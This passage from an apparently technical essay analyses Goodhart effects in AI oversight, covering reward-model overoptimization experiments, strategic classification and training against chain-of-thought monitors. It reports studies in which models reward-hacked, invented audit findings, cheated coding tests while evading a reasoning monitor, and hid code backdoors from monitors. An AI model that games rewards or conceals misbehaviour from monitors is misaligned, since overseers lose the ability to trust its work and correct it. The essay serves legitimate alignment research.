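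The balance also shifts as training proceeds. If G and N start with equal variance, half of the first gains are real. Once training has made most outputs good and G's variance has fallen to a quarter of N's, only a fifth of the next gains are real. This may partly explain why, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, high reward goes with real quality early in training and with superficial features later. The earlier forecasts from *Value Dynamics*, for small models trained on a judge's favourite answers, used the same principle.

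In *Better Call Reward*, the nuisance moved and the goal didn't. Every surface feature that the reward favoured shifted substantially in the rewarded direction.

Whether training on S will spoil H depends on what training can most easily change to raise S, and whether H responds to the same thing. If the easiest thing to change is quality itself, H's correlation may fall, but this does no harm. If it is a nuisance that doesn't affect H, S loses its value, but H stays as useful as before, and its flat average shows that nothing has improved. The dangerous case is a nuisance that affects both S and H, because training on S then raises H's average and makes H worse at finding the bad outputs.

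Changing the form of S can change the easiest way to raise it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation by itself, either by rating how concerning its findings were or by marking whether it identified a planted behaviour. Both scores rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and used half of the training cases to test whether the auditor would raise a false alarm. On evaluations kept out of training, audit quality reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. The realism of the investigations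 rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although no part of the reward measured it separately. Including harmless targets penalised invented findings, which probably explains much of the difference, since Rosu and Wang found that false alarms stayed rare only when training included such targets.

The rule is hard to apply because people are not very good at predicting what training will change. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies would affect the others. Contestants submitted either predictions or theories that a language model turned into predictions, which were scored by their rank correlation with the real results. The best score was 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how blank entries are treated, and the highest possible was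 about 0.85. That is clearly better than guessing, but too weak to justify choosing a held-out check by theory alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring the pressures instead, with a formal decomposition of which parts of a training process make a trait more common.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Two of them, regressional and extremal, require only selection.

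In *regressional* Goodhart, a high score reflects both quality and luck, so quality falls short of the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind to deal with because one can discount the score. In the linear model, an output that scores 4 on S has an expected quality of 2. Discounting gives a more accurate estimate, but selecting by an imperfect measure can still miss the best outputs.

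In the *extremal* case, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. The developer may have fitted a simple model to ordinary cases, leaving out terms that are too small to notice there but become large at the extremes. Or the world itself may be different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant use wind as an example. Instruments read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

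*Causal.* The overseer's own action breaks the relationship. A company that uses a good model of local wind speeds to site its windmills can still go wrong, because a large number of windmills slows the wind. The model needn't have contained any error. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three versions, which differ in where the overseer intervenes:

- The overseer can act on a cause that the goal and the measure share. Their example is a teacher whose pupils take two tests. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, both scores rise, but the pupils now differ less in that skill, so the scores correlate less. The pupils may be no worse off. Training that raises an agent's general programming ability would have the same effect on S and G.
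- The overseer can act on a link in the chain that leads from the goal to the measure. Suppose correct code passes the visible tests and a monitor bases its score on the test report. If training makes the visible tests pass in every case, the report no longer depends on correctness. The score goes up, the goal may not change at all, and the two become independent.
- The overseer can set the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. The grades then carry no information about learning.

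Training reinforces direct manipulation of a measure only if the manipulation raises the reward that the training algorithm uses. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose goal is a high reward number in its log files. If the agent edits the log but the algorithm uses a separate copy of the reward, the edit doesn't change that copy, so training doesn't reinforce the edit. Training does reinforce passing more tests to raise the logged number, because that also raises the reward the algorithm uses.

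In the *adversarial* case, another agent with its own goal exploits or responds to the measure. In the simplest version, an incentive leads the agent to find a cause of the measure that the overseer overlooked. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people supposedly farmed cobras to collect the money. In a subtler version, the agent does not change the measure. Suppose the overseer selects on M = G + X, where X is noise that averages zero, and the agent first selects for high values of its own goal multiplied by X. Across all cases, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, because X is negative as often as positive. But the overseer then selects cases in which X is mostly positive, and among these a high product tends to go with a high value of the agent's goal.

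These kinds of failure often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and it can be hard to tell which kind a given failure is. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal kind with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. This holds when training pads the answers, but best-of-n sampling selects among answers from the original model, which wrote at length when it had more to say, so selecting longer ones can still improve quality. Suppose informativeness accounts for half the variance of both length and quality, so that the two correlate 0.5. Keeping the longest 10% of the original answers would raise average quality by 0.88 standard deviations, while padding every answer would not raise it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis, an overseer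 who overlooks a shared cause but only selects gets a regressional or extremal effect, not a causal one.

Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but a cobra effect can occur without intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between score and quality comes from the score, whatever the optimiser intends. Gradient descent has no intentions, but it will still raise S through an overlooked cause if the model's outputs happen to vary along it.

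### Paying for improvement and getting gaming

Banks, universities and employers face a similar problem when people know how they will be judged. Computer scientists study it as "strategic classification". According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Hardt and colleagues formalised it in 2016 for gaming, where people change their features to get a better decision without changing the quality being judged. Kleinberg and Raghavan later considered people who could also improve that quality.

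Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal graph to define the difference between improvement and gaming. They treat a person's response to a decision rule as an intervention on some of that person's features. The rule encourages improvement if people's responses raise the average of the quality it is meant to predict, and gaming if they don't. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly on open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same response raises the prediction and leaves skill unchanged. The causal graphs for these two cases can produce identical data about past applicants.

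One might conclude that a rule should use only features that cause the quality. For AI oversight this would be hopeless, since a monitor's score or a test result is an effect of good work and never a cause of it. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule based purely on an effect can still encourage improvement, depending on what people find cheap to change. In their example, X causes the quality Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. A person can change X and Z, at a cost of

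½ × (c₁₁x² + 2c₁₂xz + c₂₂z²)

where x and z are the sizes of the changes and c₁₁c₂₂ − c₁₂² = 1. Maximising the reward minus the cost gives x = −c₁₂ and z = c₁₁, and quality changes by the same amount as X.

| c₁₁ | c₁₂ | c₂₂ | Change in X | Change in Z | Change in quality Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

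Every row has the same rule and the same rise in the rewarded feature. Quality improves when changing X makes Z easier to change, and deteriorates when it makes Z harder to change. Similarly, rewarding passed tests produces better code only as long as writing correct code is the easiest way to pass them.

Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can always design a rule that encourages improvement must be able to tell causes from effects. Suppose two variables are known to be directly connected, but it isn't known which causes the other. One can treat the second as the quality to be improved and make every variable except the first too hard to change. If some rule then encourages improvement, the first variable causes the second; otherwise, the second causes the first. Repeating this for each connection gives the direction of every causal link in the graph, which generally can't be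 determined from observational data alone. The proof assumes that acting on a cause can always improve its effect on average, which is true in a broad class of models with additive noise but not in all.

The theorem applies to a method that works on every graph and every set of costs, so a developer can still get a good result from one oversight signal without understanding it if the costs are favourable. Miller and colleagues also point out that the task remains possible because experiments can reveal causes. AI developers can run such experiments much more easily than employers can. They can take a thousand solutions, lengthen the comments without touching the code, and score them again with S and H. The changes in the two scores estimate how strongly length affects each, which reveals the arrows from N. Developers would still need a trial run to learn which changes training makes most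 easily.

If a developer knows which features are only correlated with quality, removing them from a check also discards information. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, analyse this choice using a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay loans. Income may affect repayment directly, while education may predict it only because both reflect social background. When applicants adapt, the relationship between education and repayment changes, while the one between income and repayment does not. They prove that a rule based only on causal features can eventually make no errors. The bank sets a demanding threshold, and applicants it would wrongly reject raise their incomes until they can repay. This requires that a high enough income guarantees repayment whatever a person's background, and that applicants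 are able to make the effort. Without those conditions, the bank has to weigh the information it loses by ignoring education against the errors it avoids when people adapt.

Leaving length out of a held-out check may lose little information. Suppose a check measures quality with independent error and its score correlates 0.82 with quality, while length correlates 0.5 with quality. Combining the two optimally raises the correlation only to 0.84. If training then breaks the link between length and quality, the combined check's correlation drops to 0.79, and if training also quadruples the variance of length, it drops to 0.72. The check without length stays at 0.82 throughout. But a developer who tuned the check on outputs from before training would include length, because it improves accuracy on those outputs.

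### What responses to a score reveal

The way people adapt to a score can also be useful evidence of what causes the outcome it predicts. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that finds that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents arrive in both predict success. If the university rewards grades, applicants study harder and do better once enrolled, which confirms that grades matter. If it rewards cars instead, applicants rent expensive ones but do no better, so the correlation between cars and success weakens. A university that refits its formula each year will therefore learn to ignore the cars.

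In their model, a learner publishes the weights of a linear formula, and each person uses a limited budget to change whichever feature raises their score most per unit of budget. The learner observes the true outcomes and periodically refits the formula by ordinary least squares. If people never adapted, the learner might never find the right weights. For example, if two features are always equal, giving all the weight to one predicts as well as splitting it between them. Once people start changing only one of the features, the two are no longer always equal, and the learner can tell from the data which one affects the outcome.

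The learner finds out only about features that people actually change. Bechavod and colleagues construct a case with two useful features, the second twice as valuable as the first, in which the initial formula favours the first. Everyone works on the first, and the refitted formula gives the second no weight because nobody has varied it. Everyone then keeps working on the first, and the learner never discovers that the second is better. They fix this by putting large weights on features that no one has changed yet, which guarantees that people eventually try them all.

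A developer could use a short training run in the same way. They would train briefly against S, label a sample of the new outputs for G, and check whether G improved along with the features that changed. If confident wording increased and correctness didn't, confident wording belongs in N, and a held-out check that responds to it is a poor choice. But in Bechavod and colleagues' model the learner sees the true outcome for every person, whereas developers use S because observing G is expensive. A run that changes only one nuisance also doesn't test the others.

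Their result also requires that the changes be real. A student who cheats in an exam raises the score without learning the subject, and the university may wrongly conclude that mastering it doesn't matter. Similarly, an AI agent that writes that it has checked its work when it hasn't would mislead a developer about the value of checking.

### How far gradient descent resembles an applicant

Applicants and models in training are most alike in what changes. Applicants work on whatever gains the most points for the effort, and training shifts a model towards whatever raises the reward most easily from where it started. This is true whether or not the change was meant to deceive. Developers who add a KL penalty explicitly penalise change, but the penalty depends on how improbable the new outputs were under the original model, so it can be small for bad behaviour that the original model already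 showed fairly often.

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has sampled it. The behavioural selection essay suggests that many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A model penalised early for a crude version of a trick may never sample the subtle version that would have succeeded. Training may therefore miss the easiest way to get a high score, and a new run or a different starting model may lead to a different result. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence on the starting point in simple simulations, in which early advantages tend to grow.

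This protection weakens if the model reasons about how it will be graded, since it can then plan much as an applicant does. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to prevail. Evidence from real models is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether reinforcement learning makes models favour their grader's preferences, and didn't find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

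Another difference is that renting the car doesn't change the applicant, whereas training changes the model that produces the behaviour. Training also reinforces behaviour regardless of the reason for it. An agent that writes correct code because its instructions ask for it and one that does so because it expects a reward get the same reinforcement whenever their code is the same. Training on S may leave both reasons in place, in proportions that depend largely on the model's earlier training. A check that only looks at outputs from similar problems can't distinguish them either. The essay's follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out the effects of a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might matter more than selection on behaviour.

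The difference is clearest with probes. A probe may be the kind of test MacDermott's argument depends on, one that gradient descent can defeat but the model by itself can't. If the probe's score is part of the reward and the training procedure can differentiate through it, the easiest way to raise the score may be to change how it relates to quality. That relationship changes only as a side effect of other changes to the activations if the probe is kept out of the reward.

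## What reward-model overoptimization experiments show

The theory predicts that optimising hard for an imperfect score can leave quality flat or reduce it, but not how soon this happens with real language models. Researchers have measured this effect mainly with reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A developer can use a reward model's score as the oversight signal (S), either to choose among answers or to train the model that writes them.

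### A large model in place of people

Tracking true quality during optimisation takes a great many human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised answers against each of these proxy models and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

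They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the rise in the average gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

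Both curves rise and then fall. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score has risen by α²/4β. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping a little early loses little of the gain. Even half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at about the best of 1,400 answers, and the best of 12 gives three-quarters of the maximum gain.

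For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, but β shrank as they grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes was barely better than training for one, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

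A policy (the model that writes the answers) with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would have, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

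"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as reflecting regressional Goodhart, the shortfall that comes from selecting on noise. If that noise were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would still rise steadily with the proxy score. The paper therefore attributes most of the fall in the gold score, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers become unlike those the proxy learned from.

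The same pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language-model judges to supply the reward. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating by the judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by a common gold judge fell from 803 to 502.

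### How far a given number of comparisons can take you

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

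This result follows from a bound on how much anyone can gain by choosing with limited information. The smaller of log M and K limits this gain, so more optimisation stops helping once K exceeds log M, and more data doesn't help while K is below log M.

Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold score and examined how that score grew with M.

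| Proxy | Labels | Variation in peak height explained by √log M (best-of-n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 99.2% |
| 1.7B | Exact | 98.9% |
| 4B | Exact | 97.2% |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 95.1% |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 96.3% |

A third of the noisy labels differed from the exact ones. Reweighting the answers by their proxy scores gave almost the same fits as picking the best one.

For the smallest proxy with exact labels, the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, which explains only 57% of the variation, and to √M, which explains 80%. They barely distinguish log M, which explains 99.0%, from √log M, which explains 99.2%. Each fit has a free intercept, and √log M only runs from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range of data, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. The square root did significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

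For a developer with M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so this means increasing the number of samples, n, in proportion to M. The predicted gain grows slowly, rising by 15% when pM increases from 1,000 to 10,000. Doubling the gain at a pM of 1,000 would take a pM of a trillion.

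The rule is a much better guide to how K should grow than to where to stop. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and the theory's upper and lower bounds differ by about a factor of two in K. Even if p were 1, 300,000 comparisons could support choosing the best of anywhere from about 2,000 to 1.6 million answers. Aouad and colleagues also tested the height of the peak, not its location, and they located each peak with gold scores that a developer wouldn't have. A developer could sensibly use the rule by finding the peak once, with a sample of trusted labels, and then adding about 0.7 to K each time the data doubles. The experiments didn't involve training any policies, so it's unknown whether this works for reinforcement learning.

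### Curves that don't rise and fall

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways average true reward can change as selection gets stronger. They replace each proxy score with its rank, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer to 1 for the highest-scoring, and look at how average true reward varies with rank.

| True reward as proxy rank increases | Average true reward as selection gets stronger |
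|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Steady gain |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Rise, then fall |
| Falls throughout | Immediate fall |
| Falls, then rises near the top | Fall, then rise |

They call the second pattern reward hacking and the last one "reward grokking". The curve turns at a larger n when true reward starts to fall closer to the top of the proxy's ranking. Suppose the best answers are at the 90th percentile of that ranking, and true reward falls off with the square of the distance in rank from there. Best-of-n then peaks at n = 17. If the best answers are at the 99th percentile, it peaks at n = 197, so a developer who tested only small values of n could mistake the second pattern for the first. If the best answers are below the middle of the ranking, even picking the higher-ranked of two answers lowers true reward on average, although true reward rises with rank at first.

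Average true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once even when true reward is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it cannot. For example, suppose true reward at rank u is 0.343u − 0.625u² + 0.333u³, which rises to the 41st percentile, falls to the 84th and rises again. Its average under best-of-n rises until n = 2, falls until n = 8 and then keeps rising. The four patterns are the only possible ones if true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. Otherwise, the average may change direction more than once, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for log-normal error.

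Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 pairs labelled by a larger "gold" reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some proxies, the gold model's score rose and then fell as selection on the proxy got stronger. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best not to select at all.

A proxy can also be wrong without doing any damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The scores are wrong but still rank the answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true reward. The constant can differ between prompts, because selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose true reward has a variance of 1 within each prompt and the same average for all prompts, and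 the proxy adds a different offset to each prompt, with a variance of 9 across prompts. Across all answers, the proxy's correlation with true reward is only 0.32, but it still picks the best answer to each prompt.

Errors in the ranking can be harmless too, depending on their direction. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against several degraded versions of a checker whose exact verdicts were available for comparison. The true reward started at 0.731, and training on the exact verdicts raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With one degraded checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. With another, the true reward rose to 0.875, although the checker's score ended at only 0.619. The paper's conclusion is that training exploits a checker that overrates behaviour the model can reach. A checker that is too harsh offers less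 to exploit, though the 0.875 comes from a single run.

### What the slope reveals about correlation

Gao, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues all report the average gold score. None tracks how well the proxy still distinguishes good answers from bad among those that optimisation produces. That correlation between proxy and gold scores can behave quite differently from the average. For selection, however, one can work out the correlation from the slope of the gold-score curve.

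Khalaf and colleagues study a softer form of best-of-n, which favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one. They show that as selection gets stronger, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and proxy rank among the answers currently selected. This is again Price's equation, applied to a small increase in selection. When average true reward peaks, the covariance is zero, so proxy rank no longer has a linear relation to true reward among the selected answers.

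Ordinary best-of-n gives a similar result with the logarithm of the proxy rank. If s is the slope of the gold curve against d, and σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among the selected answers, then

correlation = s(1 − 1/n) / (2dσ)

The table shows the results for the earlier curve (α = 1, β = 0.2) and for a curve with no overoptimization (β = 0), assuming σ stays at 1.

| Best of n | Gain, β = 0.2 | Correlation, β = 0.2 | Gain, β = 0 | Correlation, β = 0 |
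|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 million | 0.94 | −0.07 | 3.75 | 0.13 |

Even when quality rises linearly with the reward-model score without limit, the correlation between them falls from 0.71 to 0.20 by best-of-1,400 selection. This drop is harmless because it comes from range restriction, meaning that the selected outputs span a narrower range of scores. The correlation's sign is more informative than its size because it shows whether slightly stronger selection would still help (positive) or would hurt (negative).

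The calculation covers only the score used for selection. We can't use the slope to determine how a held-out check (H) relates to quality among the selected answers, because that requires labels for both H and quality. The calculation is also only a rough guide for reinforcement learning, where each update does more than reweight the answers the model already gives.

### Studies that measured it during training

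A few studies have measured validity on the policy's own answers as training went on. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. A second copy of Qwen3-8B served as the proxy judge, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. They tracked the correlation between the two judges' "advantages", each story's score relative to the average for its prompt. Their training method depends on this within-prompt correlation.

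When they fine-tuned the proxy only on the expert's numerical scores, the correlation fell rapidly and the policy soon overoptimized. A proxy trained on the expert's full written reasoning held up better. They also tried repairing proxies after 350 steps by using fresh expert feedback to rewrite the judge's instructions. The repaired proxies still generally agreed less with the expert on the new stories than the original proxies had on the old ones.

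Some of that fall may be harmless. The expert's scores varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it regraded the same story, so if training made the stories more alike, noise would account for more of the remaining differences. But the expert's average score also stopped rising, which greater similarity between stories can't explain on its own.

Gao and colleagues predicted that covering the same distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same across stages. When Ye and Benton only rewrote the instructions, they found little improvement after the first repair, which suggests that this assumption failed. Repeated fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning recovered about 80% of the gain from training on the expert directly, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements.

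They also found that a proxy's initial correlation with the expert could help predict how well training would go, but not reliably. Proxies that graded by example were overoptimized sooner than proxies with written rubrics, even when their initial correlation was high. In later rounds, proxies with reasonable correlations still failed quickly. A correlation describes only the answers a policy gives now, and training can change those answers within a few dozen steps.

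*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the same with ranking accuracy. Two proxies for judging summaries, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, started out about equally accurate, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster during training. Tests on unrelated material are even less informative. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public reward-model benchmark predicted which reward model would train the better policy much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

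A reward can remain valid as the policy changes, at least in a short run where answers are simply right or wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct, and checked all 25,600 answers from a run against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. The answers got longer, but the extra length didn't earn more reward.

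The legal-reasoning study *Better Call Reward* directly reports the correlation between its training reward and the true reward over successive windows of 128 answers. The correlation stayed near zero throughout, and its final value of −0.020 is well within what chance produces with so few answers. The training reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and was unrelated to correctness from the start, so the study can't show training destroying a valid signal.

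This study shows more clearly how much the findings depend on the choice of gold measure. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, but the true reward hardly changed, because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and the trained model answered only 11% of the questions. Training had rewarded length up to about 308 words, but outputs were limited to 256 tokens, so many of the missing answers may have been cut off. A second score, designed to detect empty style, also failed. It depended almost entirely on length, and after training nearly every answer scored close to the maximum. This is a small example of a check that was left out of the reward but failed because length influenced both, though this score had never tracked correctness either. The study used one model and one random seed.

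These correlations are easily confused with correlations between average scores. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) computed average proxy and gold scores every 500 training steps and correlated the averages. Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it, so the overall correlation was negative. A correlation of this kind measures whether the two averages moved together over the run. It could be close to 1 even if the proxy ranked the answers at each step no better than chance.

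### How independent the gold model is

In these experiments, the gold score is the goal (G) by definition. For a developer who cares about what people want, a gold model is only a held-out check, and not a very independent one, because the proxies learned from its labels and tend to share its mistakes.

Suppose the gold score is human-judged quality plus an independent error, it correlates 0.7 with that quality, and the proxy has learned both parts equally well. Quality then accounts for 49% of the gold score's variance. If the relations are linear, only about half of any rise in the gold score under selection is a rise in quality, but the gold curve would look the same if the whole rise were due to quality.

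An example from Gao and colleagues shows that a gold model can give a worse answer a higher score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The answer it scored highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a structural vulnerability, which the gold model scored 0.55.

Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 family for their gold model and proxies, and they acknowledge that correlations between reward models could keep their results from transferring to real settings. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the two, which removes some shared quirks of architecture and pretraining but not the errors in the labels. For stories, Ye and Benton's expert was a separate model, stronger than the proxy, but their best proxies were again trained to imitate it.

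Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model mostly make these experiments place the peak in quality too late. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold score keeps rising after human-judged quality has levelled off. A fall in the gold score is therefore fairly strong evidence that optimisation has gone too far, but a continued rise is much weaker evidence that it hasn't.

Where answer keys exist, they avoid the problem. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used a public reward model to choose among up to 48 answers to each question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. As the number of answers grew, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, but beyond a certain point fewer of them were correct.

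## What happened when models were trained against monitors and detectors

A reward model is meant to score everything people want from an answer, whereas a monitor or lie detector lowers the reward for one kind of bad behaviour and leaves the base objective (B) unchanged. If B rewards cheating, training on both can favour cheating that the monitor misses. The penalty doesn't lower the reward for a model that does honest work if honest work is all that B rewards. The effect of training on an oversight signal (S) should therefore depend on B as well as S.

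Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), whose abstract *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes. They split a model's reward into a term for its final output and a term for its written reasoning, and classify the pair before any training:

- The terms are in conflict if reasoning that scores well can't describe the computation that earns a high output score. Penalising a coding agent for reasoning about cheating is an example, if cheating is what passes the tests.
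- They are orthogonal if some reasoning can both score well and describe that computation. A reward for writing in plain English would usually qualify.
- They are aligned if reasoning that scores well also leads to better outputs, as a reward for valid steps in a proof should.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the prediction that conflicting terms make reasoning less monitorable, orthogonal terms make no difference, and aligned terms make it more monitorable. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can detect the behaviour of interest by reading the reasoning. They trained models in two settings, one involving tracking a series of coin flips and the other planting a backdoor in code. Monitorability fell when the terms conflicted and stayed high otherwise. The predicted improvement from aligned terms has the weakest support, because monitorability started high and had little room to rise.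 Conflicting terms were also hard to optimise, which may explain why some earlier studies applied pressure to reasoning and found no loss of monitorability.

S can change class when B changes. For example, if developers repair the tests so that only correct code passes, a penalty for reasoning about cheating no longer conflicts with anything. But they can classify the original pair correctly only if they know that the tests can be cheated. Dividing the reward into two terms is also a simplification, because a judge that reads the reasoning and the output together belongs to neither term, and some rewards are not sums.

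In the best-known example of conflict, the model was rewarded only if its code passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this reward at first produced more honest solutions without more cheating, but later in training the monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the agent's reasoning but not its actions. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than cheating undetected. Baker and colleagues deliberately left out the actions to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation, and they agree that such simple cheating went unnoticed only because the monitor couldn't see the actions.

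Evidence on Levy's objection is mixed. The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code from monitors. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the code did not prevent this alone. When Anthropic added a second monitor that read only the code, the model could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the first monitor. So a fuller record may not be enough unless the monitors also fail in different ways.

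### Low detection without any pressure on reasoning

Training against a monitor may not be the reason it later misses misbehaviour. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks with no monitor in the reward. They trained each model once on a correct reward and once on a faulty one. The faulty versions rewarded exceeding a word limit, preferring a Gemini model's answer to an equally good one by Claude, and writing code that passed some tests but not all.

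By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards showed the behavior those rewards encouraged in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor that read the reasoning of the models with faulty rewards flagged only 18% of the cases where they showed this behavior. One of the study's two summary measures multiplies the share of misaligned models' reasoning that the monitor flags by the share of the other models' reasoning that it clears. The monitor averaged 0.17 on this measure, below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip, while a perfect monitor would score 1.

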